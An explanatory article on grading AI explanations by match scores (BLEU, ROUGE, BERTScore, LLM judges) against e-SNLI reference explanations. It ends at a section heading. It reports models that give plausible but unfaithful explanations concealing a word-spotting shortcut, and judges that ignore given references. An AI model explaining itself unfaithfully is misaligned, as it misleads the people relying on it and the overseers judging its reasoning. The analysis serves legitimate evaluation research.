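# Scoring AI explanations by their match to a reference explanation

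## What a score for an explanation could measure

Many AI models give an explanation along with their answer, which may be a sentence or two of text or a set of words that the model marks in the input. Some papers call this a "rationale". To grade explanations in bulk, the builders of a benchmark store a reference explanation for each test item and compute a match score, which measures how closely the model's explanation resembles the reference. Many reference explanations already exist. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) identifies 65 datasets of textual explanations, and people wrote or marked the great majority of them.

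How useful a match score is depends on what one wants to know about the explanation. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. One premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick," and its hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The correct label is contradiction, and a human annotator gave this reason: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built to train and test models that explain their answers.

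Suppose a model reads the pair, answers "contradiction", and outputs the annotator's sentence as its explanation. A score could measure whether the sentence is correct, whether it convinces a reader, or whether it gives the actual reason the model chose that answer.

### Correct, plausible, faithful

Correctness concerns the task, not the model. An explanation is correct if it gives true and sufficient grounds for the right answer, which the sentence about the stick more or less does. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, also calls this property "correctness" and warns readers not to confuse it with faithfulness.

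Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is correct, and whether or not it matches the model's reasoning. The annotator's sentence is a little clumsy, but most people would accept it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's own answer. Under Camburu's strict standard for written explanations, the model must have used only the argument in the explanation, in whatever internal form, to reach its prediction. Nobody can tell from the sentence about the stick alone whether it meets that standard, because that depends on which model wrote it.

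One model might connect holding a stick with having a hand occupied, and so find the conflict with "empty-handed". Another might answer "contradiction" without using the premise, because hypotheses containing the word "empty" tend to have that label in its training data.

The word-spotting model is plausible. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in this corpus under instructions that required one false hypothesis for each premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' habits left clues to the label in the hypothesis alone. These clues include negation and the word "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) lists "empty" among the fifty words most associated with contradiction, though whether a model detects it inside "empty-handed" will depend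 on how that model splits hyphenated words.

Both models can output the annotator's sentence word for word. The sentence is correct and plausible in either case, but it is a faithful explanation only for the model that used the stick. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) likewise concludes from Camburu's definition that a plausible and objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful when the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

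Each property can also turn up alone. Keep the word-spotting model and its answer, and vary only what it writes:

| Explanation from the word-spotting model | Correct | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis has "empty" in it, and hypotheses like that are usually contradictions. | No | No | Yes |
| A person holding a stick is standing still, so cannot be walking away. | No | Yes, on a quick reading | No |
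| A page of formal logic that derives the conflict from axioms about hands and holding. | Yes | No, for most readers | No |

The remark about "empty" may well be true of the training data, but it gives no reason to think these two sentences conflict, and a reader would find it bizarre. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) similarly observes that if highlighted words tracked the reasoning of a model that relies on such a bias, they should look implausible to anyone who did not know about the bias. The claim about standing still reads smoothly but is flawed, since people also walk with sticks.

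The same false claim would be faithful if it came from a model that had really concluded that people with sticks stand still, because an explanation that accurately reports bad reasoning is still faithful. The annotation instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for written reasoning, likewise count reasoning as faithful even where some steps contain factual or logical errors.

None of this shows that the properties often diverge. Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, point out how they might coincide. If a problem has a single natural solution and the model is competent, the reasoning that people find most plausible may also be the reasoning that gets the most answers right. A model that has learned to write human-sounding explanations would then be faithful largely by accident. How far one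 can rely on this is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by task.

The word "faithfulness" also has other uses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes researchers for confusing it with fidelity to the user's input, such as a summary's fidelity to its source. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes an explanation that only yields the same outputs as the model from one that matches the model's internal steps. This distinction matters for the stick example because the two imagined models give the same output and differ only in how they reach it.

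### Before or after the answer, marked or written

A model can write its explanation after it answers, or it can write out its reasoning first, called a chain of thought, and then answer. For the stick item, a chain of thought might be: "The adult holds a stick. Holding a stick takes a hand, so the adult is not empty-handed. This is a contradiction."

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, puts the difference in formulas. Write x for the input, y for the answer, z for an explanation that follows the answer, and r for a chain of thought. Read "~" as "is a draw from" and the vertical bar as "given". Then:

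- Explanation after the answer: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
- Chain of thought: r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

When a model generates its answer before its explanation, the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. At best, the explanation accurately reports the computation that led to y, but nothing in the formula requires it to be based on that computation.

With a chain of thought, the reasoning can at least influence the answer, but the answer depends on x as well as on r. The model still has the two sentences when it answers, so it can rely on the word "empty" and ignore the reasoning. It may even have settled on "contradiction" before writing the first step. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call this post-hoc reasoning, even though the reasoning appears before the answer. The order of the text is therefore weak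 evidence of what caused the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must be relevant to the answer. If "holding a stick takes a hand" could be swapped for its negation without changing the label, that step was irrelevant. The conclusion must also depend on the stated reasoning, and the reasoning must disclose every critical cause. A chain about hands and sticks fails the disclosure condition if the word "empty" determined the label. The model doesn't have to put every internal computation into words, so this standard is more forgiving than Camburu's. The fourth condition is soundness. Barez and colleagues don't treat it as strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they later call all the conditions jointly necessary.

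Explanations differ in form as well as in timing. Wiegreffe and Marasović define highlights as parts of the input, such as words or phrases, that explain a prediction. Ideally, highlights are short and sufficient on their own for the prediction. Free-text explanations can use any words. For the stick item, natural highlights would be "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". The free-text version connects them by adding that holding something uses the hands.

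Highlights do not show that link. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that marks "woman" and "person". The marks do not show whether it has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman. Similarly, both of the imagined models could mark "empty-handed", one because it clashes with the stick and the other because of its first five letters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same basic point about a technique that turns a model's internal states into English, arguing that a description can pick out the right thing and still be wrong about what that thing does. Free text can state the role that a word played, but the stated role may be wrong.

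### Why faithfulness needs its own definition and its own tests

In their natural language processing (NLP) paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating faithfulness from plausibility, and much later work builds on their argument. They objected that researchers judged explanations by improvised criteria, often without saying which property they meant, and sometimes treated the two as the same.

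They thought this dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for an account of the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a strange one would at least have put the judge on guard.

A system that fails in this way is easy to build. One way is to add a component that writes a text explanation of each decision and train it on explanations that people wrote. The component learns to write similar explanations, which favours plausibility, but its text may have nothing to do with the decision.

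Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can supply true explanations to train or grade against. A person who approves of the sentence about the stick has judged that sentence, and perhaps the pair of sentences in the task, but has learned nothing about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out using correct labels. An explanation should work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test that relies on the right answers brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

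A score could also measure whether explanations help people work with the model, but Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue that false explanations can help too. In it, a system shows a heat map, which colours each word by its supposed importance. It colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would find the first kind of map more convincing, accept those answers more readily, and so perform better, even though every map would be false as an account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but any correlation between plausible explanations and right answers would have some of the same effect.

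The objection to human judges seems mostly right but slightly too strong. *FaithCoT-Bench* asks people to read a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and to label the reasoning faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. Readers can catch some failures this way. If a chain concludes that the two sentences agree and the model then answers "contradiction", the stated steps cannot fully explain the answer. But readers cannot confirm that a chain is faithful, because the word-spotting model can produce a fluent chain that shows no sign of word-spotting. Šekrst and Geld note that psychologists met the same difficulty with people, who can give coherent reasons for a decision without having access to what drove it. Showing that such a report is wrong requires evidence from outside the report.

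Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and tried to identify the assumptions behind existing tests instead of proposing their own. Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Others assume that a model decides similar cases alike if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Heat maps also require the assumption that parts of the input contribute to the answer independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. The assumption about two models looks doubtful too, at least on any finite set of items, because the premise-reader and the word-spotter could agree on every one of them. Later researchers have often used intervention tests, which change the input or the written reasoning, rerun the model, and check whether the result fits the explanation.

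Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will differ on some inputs. A determined critic can therefore always find a counterexample, and a verdict of "not faithful" is not very informative if every method would receive it. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. For the stick item, a model might rely on both the premise and the word "empty". The annotator's sentence would then be partly faithful, and it would be useful to know how much of the answer it accounts for.

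A faithful explanation helps people decide whether to rely on a model by giving them some idea of how it will behave on the next case. For example, a model that reads the premise can cope with a hypothesis that has no telltale word in it, while one that only looks for such words probably cannot. Camburu observes that an unfaithful explanation can mislead in either direction, by making people trust a hazardous model or distrust a reliable one.

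## How match scores are computed, and the case of e-SNLI

A match score is usually a number between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100. Early scores counted shared words, later ones compared the meanings of words, and many recent benchmarks use a language model to judge the match between the two texts.

Several of the early scores came from translation, where the reference determines fairly exactly what a system should say. A good explanation can differ more from its reference, and the problems this causes were already visible in the 2018 paper that introduced e-SNLI.

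### Highlighted words

Highlights are the simplest case, because the model and the annotator choose from the same words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gathered seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, among them e-SNLI, a set of movie reviews and a set of clinical trial reports. They thought an exact match too strict a test, since one extra word breaks the match but rarely changes the meaning. One of the scores they used instead is token F1:

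- Precision = words marked by both / words marked by the model
- Recall = words marked by both / words marked in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference highlights for the stick item are "holds a stick" in the premise and "empty-handed" in the hypothesis. That makes four words, if the hyphenated word counts as one. Two models might then score as follows:

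| Words the model marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stick, empty-handed | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67 |
| holds, a, stick | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.86 |

Marking "stick" and "empty-handed" shows both sides of the contradiction, while marking "holds a stick" shows only one. The worse explanation still gets the higher score, because token F1 counts "a" as much as "empty-handed". The e-SNLI annotators could not have submitted "holds a stick" alone, because Camburu and colleagues required them to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction.

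*ERASER* also scores whole phrases. It divides the number of words that two phrases share by the number they cover between them, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. "Stick" against "holds a stick" gives 1/3, so it is not a match. The model that marked "stick" and "empty-handed" therefore gets an F1 of 0.5 on phrases, and the other model gets 0.67. For methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues gradually lower the cut-off above which a word counts as marked, and take the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

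These scores are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. On e-SNLI, the average F1 between one annotator and the majority of three was 0.80, which is slightly inflated because each annotator is part of the majority. The best baseline model reached 0.70. Another model scored 0.69 when trained on human highlights and 0.38 when trained without them, though its score on the labels was nearly the same (0.917 with highlights and 0.903 without). Ranking the words at random gave an area as high as 0.36 because the inputs average only 16 words. Ranking them by attention, the weights a network uses to combine its words, gave 0.40.

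*ERASER* tests whether a model relied on the marked words with separate measures that delete the words and rerun the model. DeYoung and colleagues did not present agreement with people as a sign of this reliance. But researchers often treat overlap as a measure of plausibility. In *REFER*, for example, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) accept either human judgment or similarity to the reference highlights. The stick example suggests that these two measures could rank the same pair of explanations differently.

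### Word sequences

For free-text explanations, researchers borrowed scores from translation. The best known is BLEU, from 2002, which counts n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, summarize how it works. For each n, usually from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where each n-gram in the reference can match only once. Then:

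- BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short candidates. It equals 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate. Papers usually report the final score multiplied by 100.

The annotator's sentence for the stick item was "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Suppose one model writes, "Carrying something takes a hand, so the adult's hands cannot be empty," and another copies the annotator's sentence but drops the "not".

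The paraphrase gives a good reason, but it shares only the words "a", "so" and "hands" with the reference, and no two-word sequence, so p₂ and the BLEU score are both zero. The sentence without "not" reaches the opposite conclusion, but all ten of its words match, along with 8 of 9 pairs, 7 of 8 triples and 6 of 7 four-word sequences. The product of these four fractions is 2/3, and its fourth root is 0.90. The sentence is one word shorter than the reference, so B is also 0.90, and the BLEU score is about 82 out of 100.

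BLEU is least reliable on single sentences. It normally pools matches over a whole test set before dividing, so some of the chance errors in individual sentences cancel out. Smoothed versions exist for single sentences. Even with pooling or smoothing, BLEU still gives higher scores to text that shares wording with the reference.

A variant of ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. It gives 10/11 to the sentence without "not" and 2/11 to the paraphrase. METEOR is less strict because it also matches word stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that with "people like foreign cars" as the reference, both BLEU and METEOR scored "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

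### Embeddings

Zhang and colleagues introduced BERTScore to fix this by measuring how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches. A neural network such as BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the word and the sentence around it. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions.

The word vectors of the reference are r₁ to rₖ and those of the candidate are c₁ to cₗ, all scaled to length 1. The dot product rᵢ · cⱼ is then the cosine similarity of two words, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way.

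- Recall = the average over i of maxⱼ (rᵢ · cⱼ)
- Precision = the average over j of maxᵢ (rᵢ · cⱼ)

Recall is the average similarity between each word of the reference and the most similar word in the candidate. Precision is the same average computed for each word of the candidate against the reference, and F1 combines the two as before. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence than common ones, so the "a" in "holds a stick" would count for less.

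In practice the raw values fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired up a million random sentences for each language and embedding model, took their average score b, and rescaled each score s to (s − b)/(1 − b). Rescaling preserves rankings but can greatly change a reader's impression of the scores. If unrelated sentences averaged 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 would become 0.40.

BERTScore should give "carrying" and "holds" a high similarity. It also handles word order better than a score based on short n-grams, because the vector for a word reflects its context. The n-gram score barely changes when "A because B" becomes "B because A", though the direction of a "because" matters a lot in an explanation. BERTScore would probably stay high despite the missing "not", because ten of the eleven words in the reference still have an identical counterpart. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026),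 a paper on explaining recommendations, notes more generally that similar meaning does not guarantee that a text is consistent with the evidence.

For translation, match scores correlated strongly with human ratings. Across 16 systems translating German into English, the systems' average BERTScores correlated at 0.999 with their average human ratings, and even BLEU reached 0.971. But these are averages over many sentences, and unlike two good translations of a sentence, two good explanations don't have to say the same thing.

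### How people wrote the e-SNLI explanations

Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI by adding explanations to SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 labeled sentence pairs. They recruited 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, marked the words that seemed essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation. A reference explanation in e-SNLI is therefore a person's justification of a label they had already been given, and it doesn't necessarily describe how that person, or anyone, would have arrived at the label.

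Checks in the browser blocked some bad answers by requiring each explanation to have at least three words and not copy the premise or the hypothesis. An explanation also had to use at least half of the marked words, so that the two steps stayed connected, and some unmarked ones, since a good explanation should say how the marked words relate. For neutral pairs, workers could mark words only in the hypothesis. The instructions asked for sentences that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." Workers wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair.

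The workers still found ways to save effort. Many filled in a template, with the premise P and the hypothesis H copied whole:

- "Just because P doesn't mean H" for neutral pairs
- "P implies H" for entailment
- "It can either be P or H" for contradiction

Such a sentence fits any pair with the right label, so it explains none of them. For the stick item, it would still earn some credit on overlap because it shares "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" with the annotator's real explanation. Camburu and colleagues compiled a list of templates, flagged every explanation within an edit distance of 10 from one of them, and collected new explanations for those items, which made up 11% of the total. Some such explanations remained, and *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) dropped every training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or hypothesis, leaving about 532,000 examples.

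To check quality, Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand. An explanation that gave k of n required arguments scored k/n, and an uninformative one scored zero. The overall error rate was 9.62%. Entailment had the highest error rate, 19.55%, partly because the workers had a reason to be brief and often gave only one of several arguments. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also nearly repeats part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

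### BLEU against hand grading

The first model in the e-SNLI paper predicted a label and then generated an explanation for it. Scored against two of the human explanations, the model's explanations got a BLEU score of 22.40, about the same as the third human explanation, which got 22.51 against the same two.

Camburu and colleagues graded the model's explanations for the first 100 test items by hand, counting only the 80 where its label was right, and found 34.68% correct. They concluded that BLEU was not reliable for this task and relied on hand grading from then on.

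They also built two models that wrote the explanation first and predicted the label from the explanation alone. One of these used attention to look back at particular words in the two sentences.

| Who wrote the explanation | BLEU | Graded correct |
|---|---|---|
| A human annotator | 22.51 | about 90% (separate sample of 1,000) |
| Model, label first | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Model, explanation first | 24.14 | 49.8% |
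| Model, explanation first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |

BLEU ranks the three models in the right order, so someone using it to compare these similar systems may well have picked the best one. But the two models that explained first both scored above the human annotator while making far more mistakes. One likely reason is that a model trained on half a million explanations learns the most common phrasing, while an individual person has habits of their own. Resemblance to the typical explanation can therefore rise with correctness among models, even though a model that scores higher than a person may be correct less often.

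Some of the errors show why counting words gives such lenient scores. Given a premise about firefighters coming out of a subway station, one model wrote that "three firemen are putting out of a subway station", and that this did not mean they were putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues gave the explanation zero, although by their count it was only one word out of 20 away from being right.

The same paper has a result that favors explanations as a test. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. On the first 100 test items, 66 of the labels were right but only 6.83 of the explanations, counting partial credit. A model that relied on words in the hypothesis and never saw the premise would have had a hard time producing the annotator's reason, at least with the networks of 2018. Requiring a correct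 explanation therefore caught a failure to use the premise that requiring a correct label missed, although a model can read the premise for its explanation without having used it for its label.

### Do better scores agree with people?

The comparison in e-SNLI involved a few models and a hundred items. In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger one on models that answer questions about images. They used three datasets: VQA-X, which has fairly simple questions about photographs; VCR, which has questions about film scenes that require common sense; and e-SNLI-VE, which replaces the e-SNLI premise with a photograph.

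Three people judged whether each explanation justified the answer, with "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no" scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. This is somewhere between judging correctness and judging plausibility. Kayser and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between these ratings and each of ten automatic scores over 3,566 generated explanations. A Spearman correlation of 1 means two scores rank all the items identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

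| Score | All | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

BERTScore has the best overall figure, but at 0.293 it is still low and only slightly above METEOR's. Even BLEURT, a network trained to imitate human ratings of text, did not do better overall. The figures vary more between datasets than between scores. Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR explanations are more complex and speculative, which leaves more ways to explain the same thing. If so, the main problem is that the scores compare every explanation with a single reference, and a better measure of similarity would be of limited help.

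The correlations probably make the scores look slightly worse than they are. Three ratings per item are noisy, which limits how high any correlation can go, and Kayser and colleagues rated only explanations for correct answers, which leaves out many of the bad ones. But other evidence also suggests that the scores are poor measures of explanation quality. Ambsdorf tested a variant of Kayser and colleagues' model and found that it added details with no basis in the image or the hypothesis. METEOR and BERTScore, chosen because they had the best correlations, did not reflect this. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) looked at whether explanations help people answer questions, and found that similarity to the reference was a poor guide to whether they do.

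Researchers kept using the scores as a stand-in for plausibility. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) cites a BLEU score of 16.4 and a BERTScore of 0.909 on e-SNLI to show that its explanations match human ones better than its baselines' do. That may be true of the wording, but the scores are weak evidence of what readers would think of any particular explanation, since their correlations with human ratings were near 0.19 on the closest dataset in *e-ViL*.

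### How good the references are

A low match score may also result from a poor reference. Kayser and colleagues had people rate the references and the models' explanations without telling them which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the references in e-SNLI-VE averaged 76.2 and the best model's explanations 68.9. In a separate check, 17% of the e-SNLI-VE references got a "no" or "weak no". Some of this happened because people had written the explanations about a sentence, and the dataset reused them for a photograph. Before Kayser and colleagues filtered the reused explanations and replaced some of them, 36% were incorrect.

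In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021) used formal logic to examine references in their original setting, drawing on e-SNLI and two sets of science questions, WorldTree and QASC. From e-SNLI they used only entailment pairs, where the premise and explanation together should prove the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck," the explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it," and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck."

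An annotator translated the sentences into logical formulas, with verbs as events and their subjects and objects as participants, and then checked whether the conclusion followed. Each explanation went into exactly one of five classes. The figures are percentages:

| Class | e-SNLI | WorldTree | QASC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, nothing redundant | 31.37 | 12.24 | 17.65 | 20.42 |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 31.37 | 26.53 | 7.84 | 21.91 |
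| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would repair it | 17.65 | 38.78 | 21.57 | 26.00 |
| Invalid through a logical error | 9.80 | 6.12 | 17.65 | 11.19 |
| No discernible argument | 9.80 | 16.33 | 35.29 | 20.47 |
| All invalid | 37.25 | 61.23 | 74.51 | 57.66 |

Valentino and colleagues found that most reference explanations were invalid arguments on average and in both sets of science questions, but 62.74% of those in e-SNLI were valid. The e-SNLI sample was also small. They drew 100 examples from each dataset, but the e-SNLI percentages fit counts out of 51, in which case the 37.25% that were invalid would be 19 explanations. Two annotators chose the same class for 75% of the e-SNLI items they both labeled.

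"Invalid" is a harsh word for some of these explanations. People leave out what they expect the listener to know, and an explanation that stated every premise would be tedious. If we exclude the cases that a plausible premise would repair, 19.6% of the e-SNLI sample has a real fault. Camburu and colleagues found almost the same rate, 19.55%, for entailment when they graded by hand. The criteria differed and the match is partly luck, but about one in five seems a fair estimate for entailment, with lower rates for the other two labels.

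The valid but redundant explanations, nearly a third of the e-SNLI sample, may do more harm to a match score. In one item, the premise is that four people are bandaging a head wound, the hypothesis is that people are bandaging an injured head, and the reference explanation is "People are bandaging an injured head wound." This explanation is valid because it repeats what it should explain. A model could score well on this item by copying the hypothesis, but would lose points for explaining what bandaging a head wound involves.

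Even a faultless reference explanation may be only one of several good ones. Kayser and colleagues give the example of a girl in a photograph who looks happy. One explanation might point to her smile, and another might say that her team has scored. Both can be correct, yet they have almost nothing in common. In *LiTEx*, Hong and colleagues (2025) sorted e-SNLI explanations by the kind of reasoning they used. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) describes the scheme as having eight categories, six for evidence in the text, such as a logical conflict or a missing mention, and two for world knowledge. Of 1,002 items with at least three explanations each, 613 had explanations in more than one category. The more categories an item's explanations covered, the less similar they were. A model that picks a different good reason from the annotator's will therefore tend to lose points, and collecting three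 references instead of one only partly solves this.

### Language models as judges

Current practice is to give a language model the question q, the reference r and the candidate c, and ask whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the verdict as v = LLM(q, r, c). Related methods in driving and medicine include Lingo-Judge, a small model trained to compare answers about driving scenes with reference answers, and reasoning recall, the share of a reference's reasoning steps that appear in the model's text.

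A capable judge model avoids most of BLEU's problems. It can recognize that carrying something is a way of holding it, that "A because B" differs from "B because A", and that a missing "not" makes the explanation of the stick wrong. For short answers, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts with 3,212 annotations by 11 people and found 97.5% agreement.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that, to be reliable, a judge needs both a reference answer and a description of what the scores mean, and that describing only the highest and lowest scores worked best. The score also depends on what the judge is told to rate. A language-inference prompt in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) tells the judge to compare a model's explanation with the human one in style, coherence and emphasis, and to rate from 1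 to 5 how human it sounds, so a false explanation in the right tone could score well.

Evidence on explanations is thinner than on short answers. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three model judges with a user study and found no significant correlation for coherence or trustworthiness. The highest correlations were about 0.5, so the study may have been too small to confirm a moderate relationship. The disagreement among the judges is more worrying. Two of them agreed closely about trustworthiness (a correlation of 0.86), but the third had almost no correlation with either.

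A judge may also ignore the reference. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the false reference might name someone who never played football. They also wrote candidate answers that matched either the true reference or the false one. A judge that follows instructions should accept the candidate that matches the reference it is given.

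Many of the 13 judges did not grade by the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because judges rejected candidate answers that agreed with the false reference. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement reference matched the judge's own answer. The judges were evidently capable of the comparison, but graded by their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference.

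Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and say that all the judges suffered substantial drops, but their results look more encouraging for newer models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the version without reasoning fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Reasoning seems to help a lot, though larger models were not reliably better. The strongest judges today probably follow the reference in most cases.

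A judge that strictly follows the reference explanation measures the match, but it also reproduces any faults in the reference. If the reference for the bandaged head only repeats the hypothesis, the judge has to treat that repetition as the right answer. A judge that relies on its own knowledge might detect the fault and reward a better explanation, but its score would then partly reflect its own assessment of the explanation instead of just the match.

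## Why a match score cannot detect an unfaithful explanation

Better references and judges would fix many of these faults. But the match score would still not show whether a model's explanation is faithful, even if every reference explanation in a dataset were sound and the judge never made a mistake when comparing meanings.

The argument is short. Write e for the explanation a model gives on some item and r for the reference explanation.

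1. A match score is a function S(e, r). A judge may also read the question, but the question is the same for every model.
2. The model affects S only through the text e. How it reached its answer does not enter the calculation.
3. If two models write the same e on every item, they get the same score on every item.
4. Two such models can still decide in different ways, so that e is faithful for one and unfaithful for the other.
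5. So no choice of S can tell them apart.

A test of faithfulness needs a different form from a match score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as Faith(e; x, s), where x is the input and s is the model's own score for its answer, such as the probability it gives to "contradiction". The test compares s(x) with s(x′) for another input x′, such as the same pair of sentences without the word "stick". One of their conditions is that the result must depend on s for at least one of these inputs. The match score S(e, r) fails this condition because it does not include s. Shanklin and colleagues were considering highlights and importance scores, but the condition seems just as reasonable for explanations written as sentences.

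In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) had to build a separate dataset to train each model to give faithful explanations, because a word that influences one model's answer may not affect another's. The references in e-SNLI, by contrast, are the same for every model.

The derivation assumes that nobody consulted the model when writing r. That assumption does not hold in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), which describes finding a word that influenced the model's prediction and building the reference from that word. A match with such a reference gives information about faithfulness, because the reference contains a measurement of the model. Very few benchmarks build their references this way.

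### Two models, one explanation

Of the two imagined models in the stick example, one uses the meaning of the premise and the other reacts to the word "empty". Suppose both are trained on the e-SNLI explanations until they write like annotators. On the stick item, both answer "contradiction" and write "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Now suppose the word-spotting model reports its shortcut instead. The scores below use the version of ROUGE that divides the length of the longest series of shared words by the length of the reference, here 11 words.

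| Model | Explanation | Score | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the meaning | The annotator's sentence | 11/11 = 1.00 | Yes |
| Uses the word "empty" | The annotator's sentence | 11/11 = 1.00 | No |
| Uses the word "empty" | The hypothesis has "empty" in it, and hypotheses like that are usually contradictions. | 1/11 = 0.09 | Yes |

The honest report shares only the word "it" with the reference. Even the garbled copy without the "not", which supports the opposite conclusion, scored ten times as high as the honest report.

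A better score than ROUGE would make this gap slightly wider. A judge that understood both texts perfectly would see that the honest report gives a different reason from the annotator's, and would correctly score the match as zero.

Across a whole test set, a model that only spotted words would get many labels wrong, like the hypothesis-only network in the e-SNLI paper, and these errors would partly reveal the shortcut. A model that uses the premise on most items and the shortcut on the rest is harder to detect, since its accuracy could be close to normal. Its explanations would not reveal the shortcut either, because it has learned to write the same kind of sentence in both cases.

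Wrong answers cause a separate problem. Suppose the word-spotter answers "contradiction" where the right label is entailment. The reference explanation supports entailment, so the model can match it only with an explanation that goes against its own answer. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) dealt with this by using the true label in its prompt for the comparison with human highlights, and the model's predicted label for the faithfulness tests.

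### How much the score favours imitation

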